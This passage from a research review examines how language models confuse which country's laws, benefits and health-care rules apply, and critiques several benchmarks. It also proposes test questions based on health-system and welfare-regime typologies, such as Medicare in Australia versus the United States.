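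The expected share has a related flaw, since it assumes that a model gives one country's answer. In the example with Mexico and Spain, a model that always gave the correct value for both countries and never mentioned the United States would still say "911" for Mexico, so its observed share would be 0.5 and its US bias 0.125. The problem is worse in the real Spanish questions, because the United States, with its large Spanish-speaking population, is one of the 20 Spanish locales. A model that listed the rule in all 20 would include the American value every time and get the highest possible score.

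A better baseline would grow with the length of the list. If only the United States has a certain value, a single random pick from the 20 countries would include it 5 per cent of the time, but a random list of five would include it 25 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) applied a similar correction to a vocabulary test. Models chose the words that people in a given country use, and the score subtracted the overlap expected from choosing the same number of words at random. LocQA could likewise subtract the rate expected from a random list of the same length.

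Even so, length alone can't explain most of the intrusion. LocQA covers 46 countries, counting the United States, Canada and Switzerland once each although they appear under two languages. If a model answered a Korean question correctly and then added two more of those countries at random, the United States would be among them about 4 per cent of the time. Intrusion occurred in 17.5 per cent of all responses, including those that contained no list. Longer lists give models more room to mention other countries, but models also favour the United States. That may be fairly sensible, because more people need the American telephone code than Uruguay's.

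Two experiments in which models could not list several answers support this reading. Veselovsky and colleagues made models choose between an American option and a local one, and found that larger models were better at using the language of the question as a cue to the country. The gap between questions with and without a stated country was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 points for the 27-billion version. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 points for the small version and 20 for the large one. In LocQA, by contrast, larger models had more US bias. Both results fit if larger models are better at identifying the local answer but also more inclined to add others.

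In the other experiment, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026, *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*) asked eight models 1,320 open questions in 24 languages and told them to answer briefly and choose one place. Between 43 and 78 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, referred to a country where the language of the question is official. The share was 73 per cent in Portuguese, 70 per cent in German and 59 per cent in Korean. In languages other than English, models referred to the United States about four times per 100 questions, slightly less often than to Japan. That is close to LocQA's 6.5 per cent for erasure. However, many of the questions were about subjects such as food and dance, and LocQA also found little US bias for leisure and culture.

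Instruction tuning may therefore be less harmful than the rise in US bias suggests. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked two versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions ten times each. The base version gave about nine distinct answers per question, and the tuned version fewer than four. A base model might give one Korean user the Korean code and the next the American one, while its tuned version gives both users both codes. The tuned version would then include the American code more often, but fewer users would receive only that code. To test this, researchers would need to sort both versions' answers into the five kinds.

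### Small countries that share a language

A Honduran who asks in Spanish may get no American rules at all and still get the wrong country's. Mor-Lan and colleagues measure this with a second score, which compares how often a country's answers appear in a model's responses with how often they appear in the reference data:

regional score = country's share of matches in the model's answers / country's share of matches in the reference answers

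A country is over-represented if its score is above 1 and under-represented if it is below 1. In the reference data, a country's count for each question is the number of countries that share its answer. In the model's answers, a country gets one point each time its correct value appears.

One example is the question "What is the national currency?", asked in French and scored only for France, Belgium and Switzerland. France and Belgium share the euro, so they count 2 each in the reference data, and Switzerland counts 1. Their expected shares are therefore 40, 40 and 20 per cent. If a model answers "the euro", France and Belgium each get half the matches and Switzerland gets none. Dividing each country's share of the matches by its expected share gives regional scores of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for France and Belgium, and 0 for Switzerland.

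If the model answers "euros in France and Belgium, francs in Switzerland", the three countries each get a third of the matches, so France and Belgium score 0.83 and Switzerland scores 1.67. The answer is complete and correct, but the score makes Switzerland look heavily favoured. Like the US bias score, this one works properly only when a model gives a single country's answer. When models give lists, countries with unusual rules look better represented. The United States often has rules that are unusual among Spanish-speaking locales, so its over-representation in Spanish may be partly an artefact of the scoring.

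The broad pattern is still plausible. In Spanish, models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. Scores differed from 1 most on leisure and culture questions, by an average of 0.69, although that group has only three questions. They differed least on language questions, by 0.05, because countries that share a language mostly share those answers.

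Mor-Lan and colleagues found that a country with ten times as many speakers scores about 0.19 higher. Mexico has roughly 12 times as many people as Honduras, so its expected advantage is about 0.2. But population explains only 41 per cent of the variation between countries, so the paper overstates its role by calling models "demographic probability engines". Spain is also over-represented, with less than half of Mexico's population, while the Democratic Republic of Congo is not, despite having tens of millions of French speakers.

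Tests of vocabulary also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. In Kawasaki's multiple-choice test, nine of the ten models scored highest on words used in Spain, and all ten scored lowest on words used in Chile. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested several models on more than 23,000 questions about Latin America. Every model did better when the questions were in the Spanish of Spain than in Latin American Spanish.

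Most models tested in Portuguese leaned clearly towards Brazil, the larger country. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *P3B3*, held 74 conversations with each model, worded to fit both Brazil and Portugal, and rated the replies from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European Portuguese). Qwen3-8B scored 10.4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.6, but some newer and larger models were close to the middle, including Qwen3.5-27B at 44.5 and Gemma 4 31B at 49.2. This is only indirect evidence about which country's rules a model applies, because a model could write perfect European Portuguese and still describe Brazilian law. The scores near the middle do suggest that developers can reduce a large country's dominance over a shared language.

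Web search may not help smaller countries much, because a model that searches in Spanish still has to select which sources to use. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) searched for 1,901 news events in nine countries, using three search engines and four language models. When they simulated local users asking in their own language, 41.3 per cent of the news sources from search engines were domestic, and the share from language models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and a question about tax law might lead to an official site more readily than a question about the news.

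### When the question names the country

In Mor-Lan and colleagues' test for wrong-country errors, more accurate models tended to give the American value in a larger share of their mistakes. The correlation was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with more than 70 per cent accuracy. They conclude that better models make fewer random errors but still make the American ones.

A model can give the American rule by mistake less often than another model does, even if such mistakes make up a larger share of its errors. Suppose one model is 75 per cent accurate and a fifth of its errors give the American rule, while another is 95 per cent accurate and two-fifths of its errors do. The first gives the American rule by mistake five times in 100 questions, and the second does so twice. Someone in Mexico would be better off with the second model.

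The grading may also have inflated the American share of wrong answers. The judge had to record an American value even if the response mentioned it only for comparison, so a wrong answer followed by "unlike in the United States, where it is 21" would count. Stronger models may add such comparisons more often. Yes-or-no questions can also distort the share. If carrying pepper spray is illegal in a country and legal in the United States, every wrong answer is automatically the American one. If better models mainly eliminate mistakes on open questions, yes-or-no questions will make up more of the remaining errors, and the American share could rise without any preference for the United States. Counting American errors per 100 questions, with yes-or-no questions kept separate, would show whether the preference remains.

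## Do models get the rules right when the country is named?

Models still get many rules wrong when the question names the country, and their error rates vary widely depending on which law the question is about. In one test, the best models answered nearly every multiple-choice question about Chinese, Californian and German law correctly. In another, three free models cited the right article of Saudi Arabia's data protection law at most 40 per cent of the time. Models make some of these errors by applying another country's rule, but researchers have not recorded where most of the wrong answers came from.

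A model that gets a named country's rule wrong may not have learned the rule, or it may have substituted another country's. Suppose a tenant in Sydney asks how long a landlord can keep a deposit. An answer of 21 days would suggest substitution, because that is the limit in California. An answer of 17 days that matched no rule anywhere would suggest that the model made up the number. Both causes can apply, because a model that hasn't learned the Sydney rule may give the Californian one instead. A wrong answer can also be the named country's old figure or its rule for a related matter.

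To tell these apart, researchers have to record each wrong answer and compare it with the rules elsewhere. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, did this for American states, asking two models for three Medicaid income limits in each state and Washington, D.C. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit on both attempts for 25 of the 153 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. These were 40 and 20 per cent of each model's repeated errors, respectively, so most repeated errors had some other origin. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared wrong answers only with the American rule.

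Sometimes the answer reveals the substitution. One answer in *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of systems that look up Canadian court decisions before answering, attributed a Supreme Court of British Columbia case to the courts of Yukon. Mistakes about a document's jurisdiction made up 4 per cent of the classified errors. Most tests of public information and everyday law only count how often models are wrong about a place.

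### British government guidance

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions and answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 pairs on 16 subjects, including benefits, childcare and business taxes. Each question comes from an imagined person with a given age, education, income and part of the UK. The researchers modelled the wording on real posts from public forums, mainly Reddit, so some questions may identify the country only through a term such as "Child Benefit".

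They tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims. "You must apply within three months and include your National Insurance number", for instance, makes two claims. The same small model then compared each claim with the expected answer, which it had split in the same way, and marked the claim as supported only if the expected answer backed it up. The final score, called F1@K, combines two measures:

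precision = supported claims / all claims in the model's answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has eight facts, and a model makes 12 claims, nine of which the expected answer supports. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75, recall is at its maximum of 1, and F1@K is 0.86. The other three claims could be American rules, inventions, or true statements about Britain that the expected answer left out. Each kind lowers the score equally, so CitizenQuery-UK does not show how many errors come from another country's rules.

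The table gives the results for six of the models when they had no example answers to follow. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond the number of facts in the expected answer.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer (%) | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
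| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

Every model's median score was higher than its mean because a minority of very poor answers pulled the mean down. The clearest case is ChatGPT 5.2, whose mean and standard deviation are close to those of a model that scores 0.95 on 85 per cent of questions and zero on the rest. An answer scores zero when the expected answer supports none of its claims. A description of American rules would usually score zero, but so would a vague answer or one that the scoring software could not process. The software may have had trouble with the way OpenAI's models write, since all five OpenAI models in the test had a standard deviation above 0.3 and none of the other six did. Reading the answers that scored zero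 would be an easy way to look for cases where a model described the wrong country's rules.

The models almost never declined to answer, and they wrote far more than gov.uk would. The extra claims cast doubt on the scores. Even with perfect recall, Claude Haiku 4.5 could average 0.87 only if at least 77 per cent of its claims had support. If an expected answer had ten facts, the model would make about 27 claims and get credit for about 20, twice the number of facts. Repetition explains part of this, and the software may have split the model's sentences more finely than those in the expected answer. But the small judge model may also have credited too many claims, although Majithia and colleagues found only minor disagreements with human raters when they checked a sample of 100 outputs.

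Giving the 11 models three example answers hardly changed their average score, which went from 0.813 to 0.810. A British user would therefore usually get an answer that mostly matches official guidance, but the answer would occasionally fail completely. The models almost never refuse to answer, so users would rarely get a refusal as a sign that the model is unsure.

### The same legal problem in three cities

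A test that covers only one country cannot show whether models know British rules less well than American ones, and scores from separate tests are hard to compare. *LegalScope* (2026) reports that models averaged 82.5 on British legal exam questions and 74.0 on American ones, but attributes such differences to the sources and formats of the questions.

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The researchers took 100 requests for help from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, split equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each as a short scenario without local terms such as "DMV" and set it in all three cities. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were current in late 2024, to answer the question, cite the exact section of a law that supported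 the answer, and summarise that section. Each model answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept its most frequent response, which gave 900 responses in all.

Two lawyers looked up the cited sections and compared them with the summaries. They labelled errors as minor if the summary was still right in most essential respects, and as major otherwise. Both lawyers labelled about a quarter of the responses, and their agreement on these was 0.66 (Cohen's kappa).

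| City | Any error (%) | Major error (%) | Any error, housing (%) | Any error, employment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 | 55 | 43 |
| London | 55 | 37 | 61 | 48 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 | 79 | 41 |

The lawyers judged the summary of the law and not the answer to the question, so these figures do not mean that the models gave bad advice half the time. One response gave the correct deadline of 21 days for a Californian landlord to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, which counted as a minor error. A response about a defendant in Sydney who fled before trial counted as a major error because it cited a section that deals with offenders whose parole or correction order has been revoked.

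Curran and colleagues did not record whether the wrong summaries described another place's law, but several of their results suggest that the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of local law. The laws that the models cited most often for each city were local ones, such as the California Civil Code, the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 and Australia's Fair Work Act 2009. The models therefore usually cited the right country's legislation but got the details wrong. They could still have attached an Australian citation to a Californian rule in some cases, but they were not applying American law wholesale.

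The gap between Los Angeles and Sydney also depended on the subject. It was 24 percentage points for housing and disappeared for employment, although Sydney still had slightly more major errors on employment. Employment law in Australia is largely federal, so far more people write about it than about the tenancy law of a single state. Models made errors in 39 per cent of their summaries when they cited the federal Fair Work Act, and in all 32 when they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. A general tendency to apply American law would not produce such a large difference within one country.

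The models were also less accurate when their ten responses varied more, with a strong correlation (−0.89). Guessing tends to produce varied answers, whereas always applying the Californian rule should produce the same wrong answer each time. The correlation is indirect evidence of guessing, because responses counted as identical only if they matched word for word.

The comparison may still favour Los Angeles. Most people who post on r/legaladvice ask about American law, and removing American terms from their questions does not make their problems equally typical of London or Sydney. The models also cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, so they had fewer to tell apart for Los Angeles.

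A more recent test found a much smaller gap between countries. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on official pages from the United States, Canada and Australia. Accuracy averaged 63.4 per cent for the United States, 62.0 for Australia and 59.1 for Canada. The gap between federal questions (65.6 per cent) and local ones (56.7) was about twice as large. A person asking about parking permits in Chicago may therefore get a wrong answer more often than one asking about federal benefits in Canada.

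When Liu and colleagues gave each model the official page for every question it had missed, the model corrected more than 95 per cent of its errors. This suggests that the models lacked the right information rather than persisting with a foreign rule. The researchers attribute 72.1 per cent of the failures to not searching or not finding the right page, "rather than to gaps in the models' parametric knowledge", meaning what a model remembers from training. These causes overlap, because a model that answers wrongly from memory without searching also has a gap in its knowledge. The test also does not measure whether models substitute one country's rules for another's, because the wrong options came from altered details on the official page and plausible misconceptions, not from other countries' laws.

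### Saudi and European data protection law

The largest gap between two jurisdictions is between the European Union and Saudi Arabia, and does not involve American law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested models on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Both laws cover consent, data breaches and transfers abroad, but far more has been written about the GDPR. The test has 60 questions on each law, in both Arabic and English. Some ask which article covers a subject, some suggest an article and ask whether it is correct, and some ask about provisions that do not exist. The models could always answer that there was no such article or that they were unsure.

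On direct questions, the three free models cited the correct GDPR article 94 to 100 per cent of the time, but the correct Saudi article only 6.5 to 40 per cent of the time. They fabricated 60 to 77 per cent of their Saudi citations, mostly by giving the number of a real but unrelated article. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned responses. The 40 per cent figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 55 of its 240 questions. Missing data could hardly explain such a large gap in accuracy between the two laws.

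When the question named the law, asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference to whether the models answered correctly. Language matters when a model has to infer which country is meant.

The task is harder than answering most real questions, because someone can know that Saudi law requires consent without remembering the article number. It does show that these models signal uncertainty badly, because they gave 91 per cent of their fabricated citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1.

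If the models had filled the gaps with a better-known foreign law, they would most likely have used the GDPR. A model might borrow the most written-about law on a subject, and for data protection that is a European law rather than an American one.

Alrajeh tested whether models borrow from the GDPR by asking about rights that it contains and the Saudi law does not, such as the right to move personal data to another company (Article 20). In 15 cases where a well-known GDPR article number was available, the models never used it, though with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. The models instead confused Saudi articles with one another. On questions that had an answer, 40 per cent of their wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one, compared with about 14 per cent if wrong articles were picked at random from the law's 43. These errors look like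 partial knowledge of how the Saudi law is arranged, rather than substitution of the GDPR.

An answer can still rely on European ideas without citing European article numbers. A model that names a Saudi article granting the right to move data is attributing a European right to Saudi law. But the question presupposed that right, so the model may only have gone along with the user. Asking "What rights do people have under the Saudi law?" and counting the European ones in the answers would show whether the model introduces them without prompting.

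Errors about deadlines are even harder to trace to a source. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach. The regulations that implement the Saudi law set the same deadline, but the law itself does not. A model that attributes the deadline to the Saudi law may have taken it from the GDPR or confused the law with its regulations. On questions like this, where the deadline appears only in the Saudi regulations, the models fabricated a citation in six of nine responses.

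### Wrong options from China, California and Germany

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the law of China, California and Germany. It covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue, the researchers wrote seven versions of the facts, without any detail that would identify a country, and worked out the result in all three places. For example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval afterwards. In California, the 16-year-old may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

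These results became the options in multiple-choice questions. For each issue, the researchers defined at least three types of wrong option, including ones that reversed the correct result, applied a rule too broadly or used another jurisdiction's rule. In a question about the 16-year-old in Germany, the Californian rule could therefore appear as a wrong option. A model that chose it would recognisably have applied another country's rule.

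The full test has 6,149 questions of three kinds. In the first, the question names one jurisdiction and the model picks the result there. In the second, the model picks the option that gives the correct results for all three jurisdictions. In the third, the model matches each jurisdiction to a result from a pool of possible results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models. For the matching questions, it shows both the percentage with all three matches correct and the percentage correct for each jurisdiction.

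| Model | One jurisdiction | Combined | Matching: all three | Matching: China | Matching: California | Matching: Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 34.3 |

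Yang and colleagues do not report what share of the errors were swapped rules, but the best models made almost no errors on the first kind of question. The percentages imply 77 questions for each jurisdiction, so GPT-5.6 got one of 231 wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got none wrong. These models therefore almost never chose another country's rule when the question named one country and offered the correct rule as an option.

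How the researchers selected questions partly explains these near-perfect scores. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited matching law. If one model had applied Californian law to a German case and the others had not, the researchers would have dropped the question. This removed many of the questions most likely to reveal wrong-country errors.

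Yang and colleagues interpret the low matching scores as evidence that models confuse countries. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a problem with the format or length of the answers seems more likely. A model that swapped the Chinese and German results would still get California right, so it should score much higher on single jurisdictions than on all three together. GPT-5.6 scores only slightly higher. If the figures cover the same questions, it got all three jurisdictions wrong in at least three-quarters of its failures. Questions also entered the test only if the two models' immediate predecessors agreed on the answers, so it would be strange for the newer models to fail most of them.

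Claude Opus 4.8's errors look more like mistakes about the law. When it failed, it usually got two of the three jurisdictions right, so its usual error was not swapping two countries' results, which would leave only one right. It may have used one country's result twice, or chosen a result that was correct in none of the three.

Smaller models offer a better chance of finding substitution. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 94.8 per cent of the single-jurisdiction questions about China, 89.6 per cent of those about California and only 57.1 per cent of those about Germany, where it gave 33 wrong answers. If most of those wrong answers were the Chinese or Californian rule, and other wrong options were equally available, the model would be filling gaps in its knowledge of German law with rules from jurisdictions on which it is more accurate. The researchers can check this with their existing data,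 because each wrong option has a known type.

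## How can health systems and benefits be used as tests?

The most revealing questions are about rules that hardly any other country shares with the United States. If a model gives someone in Brisbane such a rule, the rule probably came from the United States. The source would be much harder to identify if half the world had the same rule. A typology, which classifies countries by a few defining features, helps testers find the unusual rules. In health care, the United States is in a class of its own, so questions about who pays and whether cover depends on a job make good tests. Cash benefits are harder to use because scholars usually group the United States with countries such as Australia, whose rules can be very different.

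### Five types of health system

*Classifying OECD Healthcare Systems* (Böhm, Schmid and colleagues, 2012) sorts 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by who dominates the regulation, financing and provision of care. The dominant actor in each can be the state, private firms and individuals, or "societal actors" such as non-profit hospitals and the sickness funds that run social insurance. Three options for each of the three functions give 27 possible types.

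Böhm and colleagues expected only ten of these to occur, because they thought regulation limits the options for financing, and financing limits the options for provision. For instance, a government that runs hospitals to guarantee equal access would defeat its own purpose if patients had to pay for treatment privately. Of the 30 countries, all but Slovenia fell into five of the ten types. The journal version, *Five types of OECD healthcare systems* (2013), takes its title from this result.

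| Type | Regulation | Financing | Provision | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Service | State | State | State | Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| National Health Insurance | State | State | Private | Australia, Canada, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand |
| Social Health Insurance | Societal | Societal | Private | Austria, Germany, Luxembourg, Switzerland |
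| Etatist (state-led) Social Health Insurance | State | Societal | Private | Belgium, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, South Korea |
| Private Health System | Private | Private | Private | United States |

The researchers labelled each country's financing by its largest source of health spending in 2008, which could be taxes, social insurance contributions or private payments. For provision, they weighted hospitals, outpatient care and medicines by their share of spending. In Australia, the state supplied most hospital care, which took 34.8 per cent of spending, but private providers dominated outpatient care (28.5 per cent) and medicines (17.6 per cent), so provision as a whole counts as private.

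Regulation required more judgement. The researchers asked who controls five matters: the terms of financing, what providers earn, which providers can join the system, which providers patients can use, and what the system covers. Each is worth one point, split between actors who share control. Austria gets 2.5 points for societal actors, 2 for the state and 0.5 for private actors. If the Austrian state also took control of the fees of doctors outside hospitals, it would lead societal actors by 2.5 to 2, and Austria would move to the state-led type.

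A test of American assumptions depends more on how many countries share each feature than on the five types of health system. These counts include Slovenia, which has societal regulation and financing but state provision.

| Function | State dominates | Societal actors dominate | Private actors dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| Financing | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Provision | 9 | 0 | 21 |

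Of the 30 countries compared, only the United States has private regulation or private financing of health care, but most have private provision. A question about who provides most care is therefore a poor test of whether a model applies American institutions to other countries. Twenty of the other 29 countries share the American answer, so a model that described one of them at random would match it 69 per cent of the time. On a question about who pays for most care, it would never match. These two rates are the expected shares in Mor-Lan and colleagues' US bias score.

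*EU health systems classification* lists earlier typologies, from 1973 and 1987, that also put the United States in a class of its own. But public sources paid for about 46 per cent of American health care in 2008, and Böhm and colleagues note that the private share falls below half if tax breaks for private insurance count as public money. A model's answer that Americans pay for all their own care would therefore be wrong even for the United States.

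### Questions about health care

The typology identifies a promising subject, but a good question needs more detail. The answer to "Who pays for a hospital stay in the United States?" depends on the patient's age, income and job. In the figures that Böhm and colleagues used, 53.3 per cent of Americans had only private insurance, 30.6 per cent were in public programmes and 16.1 per cent had no insurance. The questions below therefore concern a 40-year-old employee with the usual cover for someone in that position.

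| Country | Does health cover end with the job? | Who pays for most of a hospital stay? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually, unless the person pays to continue it | The employer's health plan, with a share from the patient |
| United Kingdom | No, it depends on residence | The NHS, mainly from taxes |
| Germany | No, insurance continues | The sickness fund, from contributions |
| Australia | No, citizens and permanent residents have Medicare | Federal and state governments, for a public patient in a public hospital |
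| Sweden | No, it depends on residence | The regional government, mainly from taxes |

The answers on job loss for the first three countries follow the rules from HealthCare.gov, the NHS and the German insurer SBK described in the opening section. The hospital answers match the funding sources that Böhm and colleagues describe for each country. Patients in Germany and Sweden also pay a small daily charge for a hospital stay, so calling the stay "free" is slightly wrong, but that mistake does not come from applying American rules.

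The first question is the better test because most private insurance in the United States comes through an employer, and the correct answer in the other four countries is no. For example, a model might tell someone in Stockholm to arrange new health cover within 60 days of losing a job. Sweden has no similar rule, but 60 days is the American deadline for buying a Marketplace plan.

Questions that have the same answer in the United States and the country being tested can serve as controls. For example, a tester could ask whether most pharmacies in Germany are privately owned, as they are in the United States. If a model gets such questions right but fails when the German and American rules differ, it is probably applying American rules to Germany. If it does equally badly on both, it may know little about German health care. The two sets of questions would have to be about equally difficult,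 which the tester could check by asking people who know the German system.

### Three welfare regimes

The best-known classification of cash benefits comes from the sociologist Esping-Andersen, in *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare-State*, a chapter of the 1990 book *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*. Its central idea is decommodification, the degree to which people can live decently without selling their labour. Esping-Andersen argues that this requires, at a minimum, that people can stop working when they think it necessary, without risking their job, income or general welfare. Sickness insurance, for example, would have to replace normal earnings for as long as the person felt unable to work, and require little medical proof. By that standard, a benefit that everyone receives may do little for decommodification if it is too small to live on.

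Esping-Andersen also asked whether a welfare state preserves or reduces differences in social status, and how it divides responsibility between the state, the market and the family. This produced three groups, or regimes:

- In liberal regimes, benefits are modest and often means-tested, which means that only people with low incomes or few assets qualify. Governments encourage those who can afford it to insure privately. The main examples are the United States, Canada and Australia.
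- In conservative regimes, such as Germany, Austria, France and Italy, social insurance ties benefits to a person's occupation and past earnings. The state expects families to provide much of the care.
- In social democratic regimes, such as Sweden and Norway, everyone belongs to the same generous system, including the middle class, and the state provides services such as childcare.

Esping-Andersen acknowledged that no country is a pure case. He described the American pension system as redistributive and compulsory, which does not fit the liberal type well.

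Bambra (2007) explains in *Going beyond The three worlds of welfare capitalism* that later scholars disputed both the groups and the method. The original study covered 18 countries and left out Spain, Portugal and Greece. Several researchers who added them found a separate southern European type, which also includes Italy. Its benefits range from meagre to generous, and people rely heavily on their families. Other researchers have proposed an East Asian type.

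The most relevant criticism for testers is that Australia may not belong in the same group as the United States. Castles and Mitchell proposed a separate "radical" type for Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which pursue equality by directing benefits to people with low incomes rather than through high spending. If they are right, a model that treats Australia like the United States misses a real difference in how benefits work.

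Feminist scholars objected that decommodification ignores unpaid work. A woman who cares for children at home may depend on a husband rather than an employer, so a right to stop paid work helps her little. They proposed asking how far a welfare state lets women live independently of their families. Others pointed out that the typology is based on pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits, and leaves out services such as health care and education.

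According to Bambra, the study grouped countries by whether their decommodification score was below, within or above one standard deviation of the average, so it could only find three groups. A later check found that errors in calculating the average and standard deviation had put Japan, the United Kingdom and Ireland in the wrong groups.

Powell, Yörük and Bargu, in *Thirty years of the 'Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism'*, compared 21 studies that classified welfare states. The studies agreed most on Sweden, but only 14 of 20 classified it as social democratic. For Germany, 13 of 19 chose conservative. They agreed least on Spain, where the most common label appeared in only two of seven studies. A test should not ask a model which regime a country belongs to, because for Spain almost any answer would contradict most of the studies.

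### Questions about unemployment and sickness

Answers about unemployment benefit are easier to mark right or wrong. The table gives the ordinary rules at the end of 2025. They come from the Jobseekers Act 1995 and Universal Credit rules in Britain, Book III of the German Social Code, Australia's Social Security Act 1991, the Swedish unemployment insurance law that took effect in October 2025, and the laws of individual American states. Governments change these rules often, so testers should check each rule's official page before every round of testing.

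| Country | How long can the benefit last? | What does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to 26 weeks in most states | Past earnings |
| United Kingdom | Up to 182 days for Jobseeker's Allowance; no fixed limit for Universal Credit | National Insurance contributions for the first; means for the second |
| Germany | 6 to 24 months, depending on age and work history; means-tested support can follow | Contributions, then means |
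| Australia | No fixed limit | Means |
| Sweden | Up to 300 days of benefit | Past income, with more for members of an unemployment fund |

Britain is a poor choice for a question about how long unemployment benefits last. Jobseeker's Allowance is limited to 182 days, which equals the usual American limit of 26 weeks, so a model could apply the American limit and still be right. Germany works better if the question describes a 40-year-old with ten years of contributions, who can claim for 12 months. Without those details, "six months" could be correct for someone in Germany with a short work history.

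Australia is the best choice, because it differs from the United States on both questions. Suppose a user writes, "I'm 40, I live in Brisbane and I've just lost the job I held for ten years. How long can I get unemployment benefit?" and a model answers, "You can usually claim for up to 26 weeks through your state's unemployment office, as long as you earned enough in the past year." The time limit and the earnings requirement could also come from Britain. The state office points to the United States, because Australia's federal government runs unemployment benefits. A question that invites several details therefore makes an error easier to trace than one that asks only for a number.

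Welfare regime labels would have misled a tester about unemployment benefits. Australia and the United States are both classed as liberal regimes. The label suggests a means-tested benefit, which Australia has, but the United States bases its benefit on past earnings, as Germany and Sweden do. Sweden does this despite being the standard example of a universal welfare state, and it pays more to people who have chosen to join an unemployment fund.

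Sick pay is closer to Esping-Andersen's original idea and probably makes a better test. American federal law doesn't guarantee private-sector employees any paid sick leave, although some states do. German law gives most employees full pay for up to six weeks of illness. A researcher could ask a model, "I work in Munich and have flu. Does my employer have to pay me?" If the answer is that it depends on company policy, the model has probably applied American law.

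Testers can also leave Brisbane or Munich out of these questions, to look for a default country instead of wrong-country errors.

### Programme names that mislead

Some programme names mean different things in different countries. In the United States, Medicare is federal health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Australia, it is the public scheme for all citizens and permanent residents. Canadians use the same word informally for the public insurance plans that their provinces and territories run.

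The question "I live in Brisbane. At what age can I get Medicare?" uses the name shared by the Australian and American programmes. Australian Medicare has no minimum age, and the answer "65" comes from the American programme. The test is fair because the user names an Australian city, but it is hard because the question wrongly presupposes an age limit. A model may go along with that mistake, as may have happened in Alrajeh's questions about Saudi data protection law. "How do I enrol my newborn in Medicare?" avoids that problem, and it is an ordinary question in Australia but would be a strange one about the American programme.

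The same confusion can affect tests. Ceron and colleagues instructed their grader to treat a mention of Medicare as evidence that the user means the United States. An Australian might ask how to claim a Medicare rebate, a common phrase in Australia, and get an answer about American insurance. A grader that followed the instructions literally could pass that answer. This probably affected few questions in their collection, but it could have a large effect on a test about Australia.

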